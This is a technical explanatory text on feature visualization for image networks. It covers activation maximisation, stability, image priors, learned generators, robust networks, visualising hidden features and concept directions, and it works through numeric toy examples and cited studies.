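A small change to the highest-scoring input can sharply lower its score. Suppose an input is a single number between 0 and 1 and its score has two triangular peaks. A narrow peak at 0.2 has height 2 and falls to 0 at a distance of 0.05 on either side. A broad peak at 0.6 has height 1 and falls to 0 at a distance of 0.3 on either side. The score is 0 everywhere else.

The strongest example is at 0.2. If the input can change by up to 0.1, the lowest score around the narrow peak is 0, and the lowest around the broad peak is 1 − 0.1/0.3, or about 0.67. If the category includes every input that scores above 0.5, a change of less than 0.04 can move the strongest example out of the category, while the input at 0.6 stays in it for any change below 0.15. Dix's perturbation test would therefore favour the input at 0.6.

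A single search usually finds the broad peak here because it is wider. With small steps and a random start, a search has a 60% chance of reaching the broad peak, a 10% chance of reaching the narrow one, and a 30% chance of starting on flat ground, where it can't move. If one runs nine searches and keeps the highest score, as Erhan and colleagues did, the result is the narrow peak whenever at least one search reaches it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Restarts make the search more likely to find the strongest example but, in this case, less likely to find a stable one.

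To look for stability directly, one can maximise the worst score in a neighbourhood instead of the score at a point:

stable centre = the input x that maximises [the minimum of score(x + d) over all changes d of size r or less]

For a network with several classes, a suitable score is the margin between the logit of the chosen class and the highest logit among the others. If the lowest margin over all changes to the input of size r or less is positive, none of those changes alters the class.

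The program needs one search inside another. The inner search starts near x and goes down the gradient to find the worst nearby input. The outer search computes the gradient at that input and uses it to move x. Hein and colleagues solved a similar inner problem for a different purpose. They searched near images of random noise for the image that made a network most confident, then trained the network to be unsure about it. Each search took 40 steps and could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the noise images alone had left the network confident about other images close to them.

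A 100-step search for a stable centre requires about 4,100 gradients instead of 100 if each outer step includes 40 inner steps. The inner search may also miss the worst input, which would make x seem more stable than it is.

The result also depends on the radius r. When r is 0, the objective is ordinary activation maximisation. In the example with two peaks, the objective is higher at the narrow peak when r is below about 0.027, and higher at the broad peak when r is above that. As with Dix's test, a person has to decide which changes are small enough to count.

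A stable example may not be typical either. If r is 0.1 for each feature in the skin network, the lowest probability within that range of (1, 1) is 0.880, at (0.9, 0.9). Around the typical patch, (0.75, 0.75), the lowest is 0.706, at (0.65, 0.65). The search for a stable centre therefore ends at (1, 1), the same corner as the ordinary ascent, which is a quarter of the scale away from the typical patch on both features.

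## Keeping generated images recognisable

An unrestricted search produces unrecognisable images. They may contain traces of a beak or a wheel, but a fine pattern of dots and stripes covers these traces, and the network responds strongly to the pattern. One remedy is to give the search a prior, meaning any penalty, restriction or learned model that keeps the image close to real ones. The other is to train the network differently, so that following its gradient changes the image in ways people can recognise.

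### Where the noise comes from

A pattern has a high frequency if its brightness goes up and down within a few pixels, and a low frequency if it changes gradually across the picture. Photographs are mostly low-frequency, because skies, walls and skin vary slowly. A plain gradient search adjusts each pixel as a separate number, with no preference for low frequencies.

Very small changes to all the pixels can add up to a large change in the logit. Suppose a photograph is stored as 120,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the logit's derivative with respect to each number is either 0.01 or −0.01. If a program moves every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the logit, the logit rises by about 120,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 12. That is enough to change almost any classification, though people would see at most a faint grain in the image.

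This explains why noise can raise the score, but not why the noise is so fine. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the answer to strided convolution and pooling. The stride of a convolutional layer is the distance between one position of its filter and the next. A filter three pixels wide that moves along a row two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixel 3 lies under two positions and pixel 4 under only one. For each pixel, the backward pass adds up the derivatives from every position that covers it. If all the weights are 1 and each position sends back a derivative of 1, the derivatives from pixel 2 onwards are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. On a two-dimensional image the same thing happens in both directions, and the derivatives form a grid of 1s, 2s and 4s. The filter responds only to the brightness of an area, but following its gradient adds a regular pattern one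 pixel wide.

Pooling layers shrink an image by reducing each small block to one number. Max pooling keeps the largest number in the block, so the backward pass sends the whole derivative to the pixel that held it and, in a block of four, zero to the other three.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, suggest a further cause. The first layer of an image network contains filters that respond to edges of different frequencies. Across four networks, the five lowest-frequency filters had a mean activation of 90 on real photographs, and the five highest-frequency filters had a mean of 5.4. A unit in the next layer that relied equally on both kinds would need weights about 17 times larger on the high-frequency filters. Since the backward pass multiplies by the same weights, it would send about 17 times as much gradient towards fine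 patterns. Yosinski and colleagues call this explanation tentative and say it needs more study.

Neither explanation covers every case. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that images generated from a vision transformer had far more high-frequency content than real photographs, even though the search method favoured low frequencies. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG. The checkerboard argument would predict the opposite, because VGG has pooling layers, while a standard vision transformer has neither pooling layers nor overlapping patches.

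### The repaired objective

The general repair is to add the probability of the input to whatever the search is maximising:

maximise: score(x) + λ × log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the input x in real data, and λ sets how much this probability counts. At every step, the program adds to the image the gradient of the score and λ times the gradient of log p(x). In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues also add a little random noise, which makes different runs end on different images. They point out that a search without a prior is the special case in which all images are equally likely.

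This objective can change which kind of central example the search finds. If the score is the logarithm of the class probability and λ is 1, the sum equals log p(x given the class) plus a constant, by Bayes' rule. The program then searches for the most probable member of the class, provided that the network's probability and the prior are accurate.

The small skin network shows how the two terms balance. Its logit alone leads to the corner (1, 1), while the irregular patches in the data centre on (0.75, 0.75). Suppose the prior is a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) centred there, with standard deviation 0.1 for each feature, and λ is 1. For each feature, the gradient of log p is (0.75 − x)/0.01, a pull towards the centre that grows with distance. At about (0.773, 0.773) the logit pushes each feature up with a derivative of 2.26, the prior pulls it down with the same force, and the search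 stops. Other widths give other answers:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Where the search ends | Probability of "irregular" |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | (1, 1) | 0.908 |
| 0.3 | (0.90, 0.90) | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | (0.773, 0.773) | 0.816 |
| 0.02 | (0.751, 0.751) | 0.801 |

Simonyan and colleagues penalise squared pixel values, which is equivalent to using a Gaussian prior centred on the average training photograph. This is a poor model of photographs because it gives static the same probability as a face with the same spread of pixel values. Nobody can write down the true p(x) for photographs, so researchers use substitutes, from rough rules about neighbouring pixels to large models trained on real images.

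### Smoothing and shaking the image

The weakest of these substitutes discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The total variation of a row of pixels is the sum of the absolute differences between each pixel and the next. The rows 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 contain the same numbers, but the first has a total variation of 5 and the second has a total variation of 1. The program can penalise alternating patterns by subtracting a multiple of the total variation from the score.

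Blurring has a similar effect and needs no penalty formula. Yosinski and colleagues take a normal gradient step and then apply an operation that makes the image slightly more regular. Suppose the operation is a blur that replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. One blur erases the pattern in the middle of an alternating row, where every pixel becomes 0.5. The single edge in the other row becomes 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1, so it is softer but still present. Softening edges is a drawback of both methods, because real objects have sharp edges too. A bilateral filter does less damage to edges because it mainly averages pixels of similar colour.

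Yosinski and colleagues used three other operations. One moves every pixel value slightly towards zero at each step, so that no single pixel dominates. Another sets the faintest pixels to zero. The last removes the pixels that contribute least to the activation, estimated by multiplying each pixel's value by its derivative. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that complemented each other. They report that a viewer could nearly always guess the class from a set of the resulting images, but they judged the images themselves.

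Smoothing only affects small areas. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an image for "bell pepper" made this way may contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. They ask whether the network ever learned the shape of a whole pepper, or only the shiny green skin. The network may instead have learned the shape, but adding more skin is easier when the search changes individual pixels.

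A stronger requirement is that the image should keep its score when it is shifted, rotated or rescaled slightly. The program therefore makes a small random change of this kind before computing each gradient. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rescaling of up to 5%, rotations of up to 5 degrees, and then a second shift of up to 8 pixels. In the stride example, shifting the row by one pixel turns the derivatives 1, 2, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 2, 1. Over many steps, the derivative at each pixel averages 1.5, so the checkerboard cancels out.

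A search with random shifts raises the average score over all the shifted versions of the image. It resembles the search for a stable centre, which raises the worst score in a neighbourhood, but it takes less computation because each step still needs only one gradient. It does not protect against changes that the program never applies.

### Climbing on frequencies

Any image is a sum of waves with different directions and frequencies. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. The program can store the image as Fourier coefficients, which encode each wave's magnitude and phase, and run gradient ascent on these coefficients instead of the pixels.

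*Feature Visualization* scales the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy in real images. A step of a given size then changes the coarse waves much more than the fine ones. This is like measuring roughness from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 in the skin network. The best possible input stays the same, but the steps change direction, so the search may end at a different peak. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether this scaling is really a prior. The activation kept rising with more steps, so the scaling may only help the search reach the same result faster. But it appeared to reduce noise even without any other prior.

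Fel and colleagues went further and fixed the magnitude of each wave at its average over ImageNet, so their program adjusts only the phases. They chose this approach because people recognise objects mainly from phase. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to search and prevents any intermediate image from having an unnatural amount of fine detail. The only other techniques they use to keep the images recognisable are random cropping and random noise.

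They made images for 500 classes from each of three networks and gave them to six other classifiers. For the images made from a vision transformer, these classifiers chose the intended class 48% to 84% of the time, compared with 25% to 62% for the older Fourier method. For ResNetV2, the range was 82% to 97%, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier method. Agreement among seven networks is good evidence that an image doesn't just reflect the quirks of one network, although networks trained on the same photographs can share quirks.

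Fel and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. The full method gave an average logit of 5.12 on another vision transformer, FlexiViT. Without the cropping, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas, the logit rose to 11.7, but the images were further from real ones. The skin network showed the same trade-off between the strongest response and the most typical image, with the prior lowering the probability from 0.908 to 0.816.

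Fixed magnitudes can also be too strict. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) compares ways of editing a real photograph to strengthen one feature. Edits that kept the photograph's Fourier magnitudes were slightly noisier and had less contrast than edits that could change the Fourier coefficients freely. Fel and colleagues note that an informative image may have to depart from the frequencies typical of natural images, for example when a network relies on something that real images rarely contain.

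### Learned models of real images

In 2016, Nguyen and several co-workers replaced the search over pixels with a search over the input codes of a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. Each code has 4,096 numbers, the size of one layer of activations in CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. An image for the classifier has 154,587, about 38 times as many. The generator learned to rebuild photographs from those activations, while a second network, trained to tell real images from generated ones, pushed it towards realistic results. To find an image for "candle", the program runs a code through the generator, passes the resulting image to the classifier, and sends the derivatives back through the classifier and generator to the code. Changing one number in the code usually alters many pixels together, for example by changing the colour of a whole object.

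The images had natural colours and whole objects, but those for each unit varied little and resembled the nine real photographs that activated it most. A 2017 version added a learned prior for the codes and a little noise at every step, which made the images more varied. Generators are also useful for boundary cases, since the search can target any output.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real photographs instead of raising the logit. It runs photographs of a class through the network and records the activations of every channel (one filter applied at all positions) in five layers. It then changes an image until each channel's activations have the same distribution as in the photographs, by sorting both lists of activations and penalising the mean squared difference between them. Suppose a channel's sorted activations are 0, 0, 0, 5 in the photographs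 and 0, 5, 5, 5 in the generated image. The penalty is (0 + 25 + 25 + 0)/4 = 12.5. The generated image contains too many copies of the feature, and removing two of them brings the penalty to zero. Since sorting discards positions, the penalty within a channel doesn't depend on where the remaining copy is.

This method searches for a typical image, and its objective doesn't include the network's score. Görgün and colleagues measured how often the network under study put the generated images in the intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate network that matches images with descriptions, did the same. They also tested DeepInversion, an earlier method that raises the class score while matching summary statistics of the activations.

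| Images | ResNet50 chooses the class | CLIP chooses the class | ViT-L-16 chooses the class | CLIP chooses the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier search | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| Fixed magnitudes | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | – | – |
| Distribution matching | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

The first two columns of figures are for images made from ResNet50, a convolutional network, and the last two are for those made from ViT-L-16, a vision transformer. CLIP recognised the new images about as often as it recognised real photographs. Participants in a 58-person study also described images in their own words, and a text-comparison program scored how close each description was to the class name. The median score was over 0.2 higher for distribution matching than for the other methods.

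The figures for the older methods need some caution. Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers usually recognised their fixed-magnitude images, but in this comparison the network that produced such images recognised fewer than half of them. The two teams used different networks and image sizes, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but so large a gap suggests that the older method depends heavily on its settings and that a rival team may not have found the best ones.

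Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the activation in the objective but stopped looking for a single best image. They consider all distributions of images whose average activation reaches a chosen level. From these, they pick the one closest to natural images by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It has a simple form:

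q(x) = p(x) × exp(β × activation(x)) / Z

β increases with the chosen level, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of q(x) is log p(x) + β × activation(x) minus a constant, which is the repaired objective again, but Zhou and colleagues draw samples from q instead of searching for its peak.

In high dimensions, the most probable point can be far from almost every sample. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 120,000 dimensions has its most probable point at the centre, but almost every sample lies about √120,000 ≈ 346 away. If photographs followed a Gaussian distribution, the most probable one would be the average of them all, a blur unlike any real photograph.

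Zhou and colleagues draw samples with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the activation at that estimate, and uses that gradient to adjust the unfinished image slightly. They tested this on 100 features inside the image network DINOv3 and compared it with the fixed-magnitude method and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce suitable images. They tuned all three methods to reach similar activations.

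| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed magnitudes | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic scores of picture quality. On NRQM, the new method is level with DiffExplainer and well ahead of fixed magnitudes, although the paper's text describes the reverse. Both scores favour images that look like good photographs, which a diffusion model produces whichever feature guides it. The human ratings are more relevant because raters judged, on a scale from 1 to 4, how clearly four images shared a meaning, though that meaning could still be the wrong one for the feature. There were only four human raters, but two AI models also rated the new method highest.

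Learned priors also require more computation. Distribution matching takes about 40 seconds per class image, compared with 23 to 28 for the fixed-magnitude method. Zhou and colleagues say their method is slower and uses more memory than direct optimisation.

### What a strong prior hides

A strong prior makes it hard to tell which parts of an image came from the network. We can compare the skin network with a second one that ignores asymmetry and has the logit 6·h1 − 3, where h1 depends only on roughness. Both searches start at (0.2, 0.4).

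| Prior | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, 0.4) |
| Standard deviation 0.1 | (0.773, 0.773) | (0.793, 0.750) |
| Standard deviation 0.02 | (0.751, 0.751) | (0.752, 0.750) |

The results differ clearly without a prior, because the second search never changes asymmetry, but they are almost identical with the strongest prior. A doctor looking at the second network's patch would see a rough, lopsided outline and wrongly conclude that the network uses both features, when the lopsidedness comes entirely from the data.

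Distribution matching has this problem directly. Görgün and colleagues point out that photographs of birds often contain grass, so matching those photographs' activations would add grass even where the feature under study responds only to beaks. For hidden features, they address this by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance. Their main results for whole classes don't use these weights, so the background in those images may reflect the photographs rather than the classifier.

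Some evidence suggests that images generated with a learned prior still reflect what the network under study has learned. Nguyen and colleagues tested a classifier trained on photographs with swapped colour channels. Images made for it with the 2016 generator had the swapped colours, although the generator had learned from ordinary photographs. They also searched for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The generated images showed branches without birds. When the researchers removed the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned one.

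These cases show that a generator can produce some unnatural images, but not that it can produce every image a network responds to. Zhou and colleagues accept that their natural-image prior may miss evidence that matters to the network but doesn't look natural. Running the same search with the score switched off is a partial check for this. If grass still appears, its presence isn't evidence about the network.

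### Softening the backward pass

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) replaces the on-off slope of a rectified unit in the backward pass with a gradual one, such as the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 is below the unit's sum. The method uses no prior and doesn't change the network's outputs.

In the rectified version of the skin network, a search at (0.2, 0.4) could not move. At that point, the gradual slope with a standard deviation of 1 lets through 0.115 and 0.345 of the signal. This gives a search direction with components 1.38 and 4.13 for the two features, and a step of size 0.1 leads to about (0.34, 0.81). The logit there is 0.76, so the search is no longer stuck and has crossed the boundary. However, the new direction is not the derivative of the logit, so even a tiny step along it need not raise the score.

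On ordinary photographs, ten such steps towards "ostrich" produced visible necks, eyes and beaks, while ten normal gradient steps produced mostly noise. The paper supports the claim of recognisability only with example pictures. Its measurements are for a related task, marking the parts of an image that influence the network's output, where the softened pass did better in 46 of 60 comparisons.

### Robust networks

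The noise in generated images is closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that people see no difference, but enough that the network classifies them differently. In adversarial training, a program searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network trains on the changed images. This makes the network robust, meaning that small changes to an image rarely alter its classification. Fel and colleagues note that high-frequency patterns appear less often in images generated from robust networks.

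Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues plotted input gradients as pictures in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The gradients of robust networks followed the edges and other visible features of the object without any smoothing or other prior, whereas those of ordinary networks looked like noise.

A simple model in the same paper suggests a reason. Suppose one feature has the right sign for 95% of inputs, and 100 others are each weakly related to the class, with an average of 0.3 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the 100 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time, and an ordinary network would learn to use it. But an adversary who can change every feature by 0.6 can shift the average from 0.3 to −0.3, which makes the sign of the mean wrong about 99.9% of the time. If the strong feature is always 1 or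 −1, the same change can't reverse its sign, so relying on it still gives 95% accuracy. A robust network therefore has to ignore the weak features, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs but makes its gradient point along the strong feature instead of spreading over the 100 weak ones.

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* offers a geometric explanation. Suppose a classifier's score is the weighted sum w·x, with no constant term, so that its input gradient is w. The distance from an image x to the boundary is |w·x| divided by the length of w. This distance also measures how well the gradient lines up with the image, so moving the boundary away from the training images necessarily makes the gradient look more like them. The relation is looser for deep networks.

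In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used these gradients to raise the score of a class in one robust network, and got recognisable objects without a generator. But their searches started from random draws from a Gaussian fitted to images of the class, so the starting points already carried some information about its usual colours and layout.

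Robust networks avoid much of the doubt about where an image's content came from, but their images may not show what the original network learned. A hospital that wants to understand its existing skin classifier can't retrain it to make it robust and then assume the new network's images also describe the old one. As the simple model shows, the two networks may classify most patches alike while relying on different features.

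*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested whether robust gradients pick out features that human vision also uses. The researchers altered photographs of animals by following the gradients of ordinary or robust networks, with the same limit on the total change to the pixels, and asked people which of nine categories each image belonged to. Changes made with ordinary networks hardly affected people's answers, but changes made with robust networks often led them to report a different animal, and could steer them towards a category chosen in advance. Since the limit was the same for both kinds of network, the difference must come from the direction of the changes rather than their size.

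## Generating examples for hidden features

When a search increases the logit for "lemon", the person looking at the resulting image already knows what it is supposed to show. Hidden features have no such labels, so after a program generates an image that makes one unit in the fifth layer respond strongly, someone has to work out which property of the image the unit is responding to.

Hidden features are easy to identify in the skin network. Gradient ascent on the activation h1 from the patch at (0.2, 0.4) leads to (1, 0.4). Anyone comparing the two patches would see that the second has a rougher edge and could name the feature. In a network trained on photographs, the same kind of search changes colours, textures and shapes together, and the feature may not correspond to any word.

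### Objectives for targets inside the network

The search algorithm is the same except for the number it increases. Let a[p, c] be the activation of channel c at position p in the chosen layer.

| Target | Number to raise |
|---|---|
| One unit | a[p, c] |
| Channel | sum over p of a[p, c] |
| Layer | sum over p and c of a[p, c]² |
| Direction | sum over c of w[c] × a[p, c], at one position or added over all of them |
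| Sparse autoencoder latent | max(0, b + sum over c of e[c] × a[p, c]), at one position or added over all of them |

Suppose a layer has two channels and three positions, with activations of 0, 3 and 1 in the first channel and 2, 0 and 0 in the second. The middle unit of the first channel scores 3, the first channel scores 4, and the layer scores 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. A direction with weights 1 and −1 scores 4 − 2 = 2 over all positions. A latent with those weights and a constant b of −1.5 scores 1.5 at the middle position and 0 at the other two.

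A search on one unit changes only the part of the image that feeds into it, whereas a search on a channel can repeat the feature across the whole image. *Feature Visualization* used channels for most of its images. The layer objective, known as DeepDream, is less useful for studying a single feature because it strengthens whatever the layer already responds to in the starting image. It maximizes the sum of the squared activations, and the derivative of each square is twice the activation, so a unit with an activation of 3 gets a weight of 6, a unit with an activation of 1 gets a weight of 2, and inactive units get none.

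A direction is a weighted sum of activations, so it can combine several units. *Feature Visualization* added a unit for "black and white" to one for "mosaic" and got a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often gave images that seemed meaningful, though less often than single units did. The researchers wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions.

One way to choose a direction is to take the one along which a set of data varies most. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, did this with CLIP's output for a mixture of human and AI-generated paintings. The two groups largely separated along the leading directions, although nobody had trained CLIP to separate them. To find out what the main direction meant, Asperti searched for small changes to AI-generated paintings that would move them along it. One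 painting's position along the direction went from 0.03 to 0.43, a large move for outputs scaled to length 1, while no colour value changed by more than 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. People could hardly see the difference, so the altered painting gave them almost no clue to what the direction meant.

Sparse autoencoders provide another set of targets. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of numbers, called latents, most of which are 0 for any one input. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on generating text for such latents, targets them because language models probably represent far more features than a layer has dimensions, in overlapping directions that don't line up with single units. *SALVE* (2025) maximises a latent of an image network while penalising squared pixel values and total variation. Because a latent is inactive for most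 inputs, its gradient is often zero at the starting point. A program can avoid this by maximising the latent's value before negative values are set to 0, or by starting from an input that already activates the latent.

### Several forms and mixed units

A single image can be misleading about what a feature detects, even if everything in the image activates the feature. In *Feature Visualization*, an ordinary search on one unit of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, so fur texture was a better description. Real photographs that activated the unit supported this description, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

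Another unit responded to several kinds of ball, which look different but are obviously related. A third responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. An image of a cat would be a true example of what activates this third unit, but anyone who saw only that image would not expect the unit to respond to a car.

Researchers usually look at the nine photographs that activate a unit most strongly. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that these may show only one of the several types of feature that the unit responds to.

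The argument about overlapping directions suggests how mixed units can arise. Suppose a layer has only two units but represents three things, with these activations:

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Latent with weights 0.8 and −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit responds to both cats and cars. The latent combines the two units so that their responses to a car cancel out, and the cut-off at 0 removes the negative sum for a tree. Generating images for the latent is therefore more useful here than generating more images for the first unit. But if a feature has several forms that belong together, like the balls, a person still needs to see more than one example.

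### Getting more than one image

The simplest remedy is to start the search from different images. Random starts may not be enough, since Erhan and colleagues found that most of theirs led to roughly the same image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, started from averages of similar photographs instead. For a hidden unit, their program

1. runs 50,000 photographs through the network and keeps the 1,000 that activate the unit most
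2. records the activations of the unit's layer for each of these, which gives 4,096 numbers per photograph in the sixth layer
3. reduces these numbers to 50, and then to a position on a two-dimensional map where similar photographs lie close together
4. divides the map into a chosen number of clusters
5. averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and starts one search from each average.

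In an eight-layer network, the images generated for a single unit showed no noticeable variety in the first two layers. From the third layer on, they differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they differed in the number and kind of objects. The units were hand-picked. One unit in the sixth layer gave an image that looked like a mix of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest calling it a "something underwater" unit. The unit may respond to that broad idea, or the clusters may have failed to separate the animals from the divers. Two other methods of tracing the unit's response back to the pixels didn't show which explanation was right.

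Different starting images don't guarantee different results. For some units, searches that started from average images resembling a photocopier and a truck both ended on a yellow dog. When the final images do differ, the difference may come partly from colours and layout left over from the average photographs. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters, so getting ten images does not mean that the unit has ten forms.

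*Feature Visualization* generates several images at once and rewards them for being different. For each image, the program first computes a table G, called a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places:

G[i, j] = sum over positions p of (a[p, i] × a[p, j])

It then treats each table as a long list of numbers and compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that are proportional to each other and 0 for lists with no overlap:

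diversity = − sum over all ordered pairs of different images A and B of cosine(G_A, G_B)

The program maximises this diversity together with the activations of the images. Because G adds over positions, moving the same pattern elsewhere does not increase the diversity. Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to eyes, and that images A and B each have stripes at two positions with activation 1, but in different places. The table G for each image has a 2 for stripes and zeros elsewhere, so the cosine is 1 and the diversity is −2, since the sum counts each pair twice.

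If the program adds an eye with activation 1 to one of the striped positions in image B, the entries of B's table become 2, 1, 1 and 1. The cosine falls to 2/√7 ≈ 0.76, and the diversity rises to about −1.51. The diversity rises even if the unit under study doesn't respond to eyes. *Feature Visualization* reports this fault, with eyes as its example of an unrelated object the term can introduce. The term can also vary images in unnatural ways. For the ball unit, it didn't clearly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls, though a person might have wanted it to. Clusters of real photographs can divide a feature more naturally, but may be less helpful for predicting how the network behaves on other data.

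### Diagonals in a diffusion model

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (May 2026), Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared raw channels with sparse autoencoder latents in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that creates pictures from text. A feature can respond to different things at different steps of the noise removal, so they found up to three steps at which each feature was most often among the strongest and ran a separate search for each step. The search changed the compressed image that the model works on, and a decoder turned the result into a picture.

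Searches that started from random noise produced only more noise for every feature on which Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared starting points. They instead had the model generate a starting picture while they artificially strengthened the target feature, a technique they call steering. The search from that picture took 100 steps, or about a minute per feature.

| Target | Highest activation reached | Usual range or maximum | What the images showed |
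|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 25 | 14.3 | 3–5 | eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur |
| Channel 1214 | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 | butterfly shapes, or noise |
| Latent 9984 | 10.6 | 3–4 | coloured strokes from top left to bottom right |

All three searches raised activations far above their usual levels, so a failed search does not explain why the channels' images were confusing. The photographs and artworks that most activated channel 25 all showed animals, but of several species.

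The most interesting result is for latent 9984, whose strongest examples in the dataset had no object or texture in common. They shared a diagonal arrangement, but their contents varied so much that a viewer could easily miss it. The generated images contained little except the diagonal, and showed it at every step and from every seed. They suggest that the latent responds to diagonal arrangements, a hypothesis that looking through the dataset probably wouldn't have produced.

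The diagonal probably didn't come from the starting pictures, because Szokalski and Modrzejewski found no consistent diagonal structure in them. But while tuning their method, they also got diagonal green strokes for latent 15, so the method itself may tend to produce them. Flipping real pictures from left to right would be a good test, because it reverses the diagonal but keeps the objects and colours. If latent 9984 responds to that diagonal, its activation should fall.

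The pictures were judged by eye, for one layer of one model, and only a selection was published. Some results also depended on the settings. Latent 14 gave a muddy, crowd-like texture at first, then a clear cable when the program shifted, rotated and rescaled the image more strongly during the search. For latent 10331, the search produced a human figure at two steps but little more than its starting picture at a third.

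### Where a graded feature stops

A classifier's answer changes at a definite point, but a hidden activation only becomes larger or smaller. To find a boundary example of a hidden feature, someone has to decide how much activation counts as having it. In the skin network, the choice moves the boundary for h1 across more than half of the scale:

| Lowest activation that counts | Roughness at the boundary |
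|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 |

Rectified units and sparse autoencoder latents have a more natural threshold at 0, where they switch off, but a unit that is barely on may hardly affect the output. Another option is to set the threshold so that a fixed percentage of the data exceeds it. Nguyen and colleagues in effect did this when they kept the 1,000 most activating photographs out of 50,000. A threshold set this way would change if the collection contained different photographs.

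One could also choose the activation at which the network's answer changes, but that activation depends on the other features. If asymmetry is 0.4, the skin network starts to classify a patch as irregular when h1 reaches 0.60, but if asymmetry is 0.8, it does so when h1 reaches 0.23.

Once someone has chosen a level t, the program can search for an input with that activation:

minimise: (activation − t)²

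The gradient of this expression is 2 × (activation − t) times the input gradient. Moving against this gradient therefore raises the activation when it is below t and lowers it when it is above t. With t = 0.5 for h1, a search from (0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.5, 0.4). Running the search from the same start with low, middle and high values of t gives a series of patches from smooth to rough. *Feature Visualization* points out that a dataset already contains examples across the whole range of activations, whereas optimisation usually gives one extremely positive example and, with some effort, a very negative one.

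A negative value along a direction can be as informative as a positive one. In Asperti's study, for example, the search could move paintings in either direction. A rectified unit's output, however, can't go below 0. A program can still minimise the sum inside the unit to show what would count against the feature, but the later layers receive 0 from the unit whether the sum is −1 or −10.

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), which introduced the search through a generator's codes, found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was, so an image at half the activation isn't necessarily half as clear.

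### Boundaries from contrast sets

A person can also supply two sets of examples, instead of a threshold, and find where the network's activations separate them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this method to turn a human concept into a direction in a layer's activations. To study "striped", the researchers collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, record the layer's activations for both, and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures. Some of their experiments used as few as 30 pictures for a concept.

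This provides the label that hidden features lack, but the result depends on the contrast set. Suppose the skin patches that show a concept have activations close to (0.8, 0.8), so they are both rough and lopsided:

| Contrast set lies near | Direction | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | h1 and h2 equally | h1 + h2 = 1 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | h1 alone | h1 = 0.5 |

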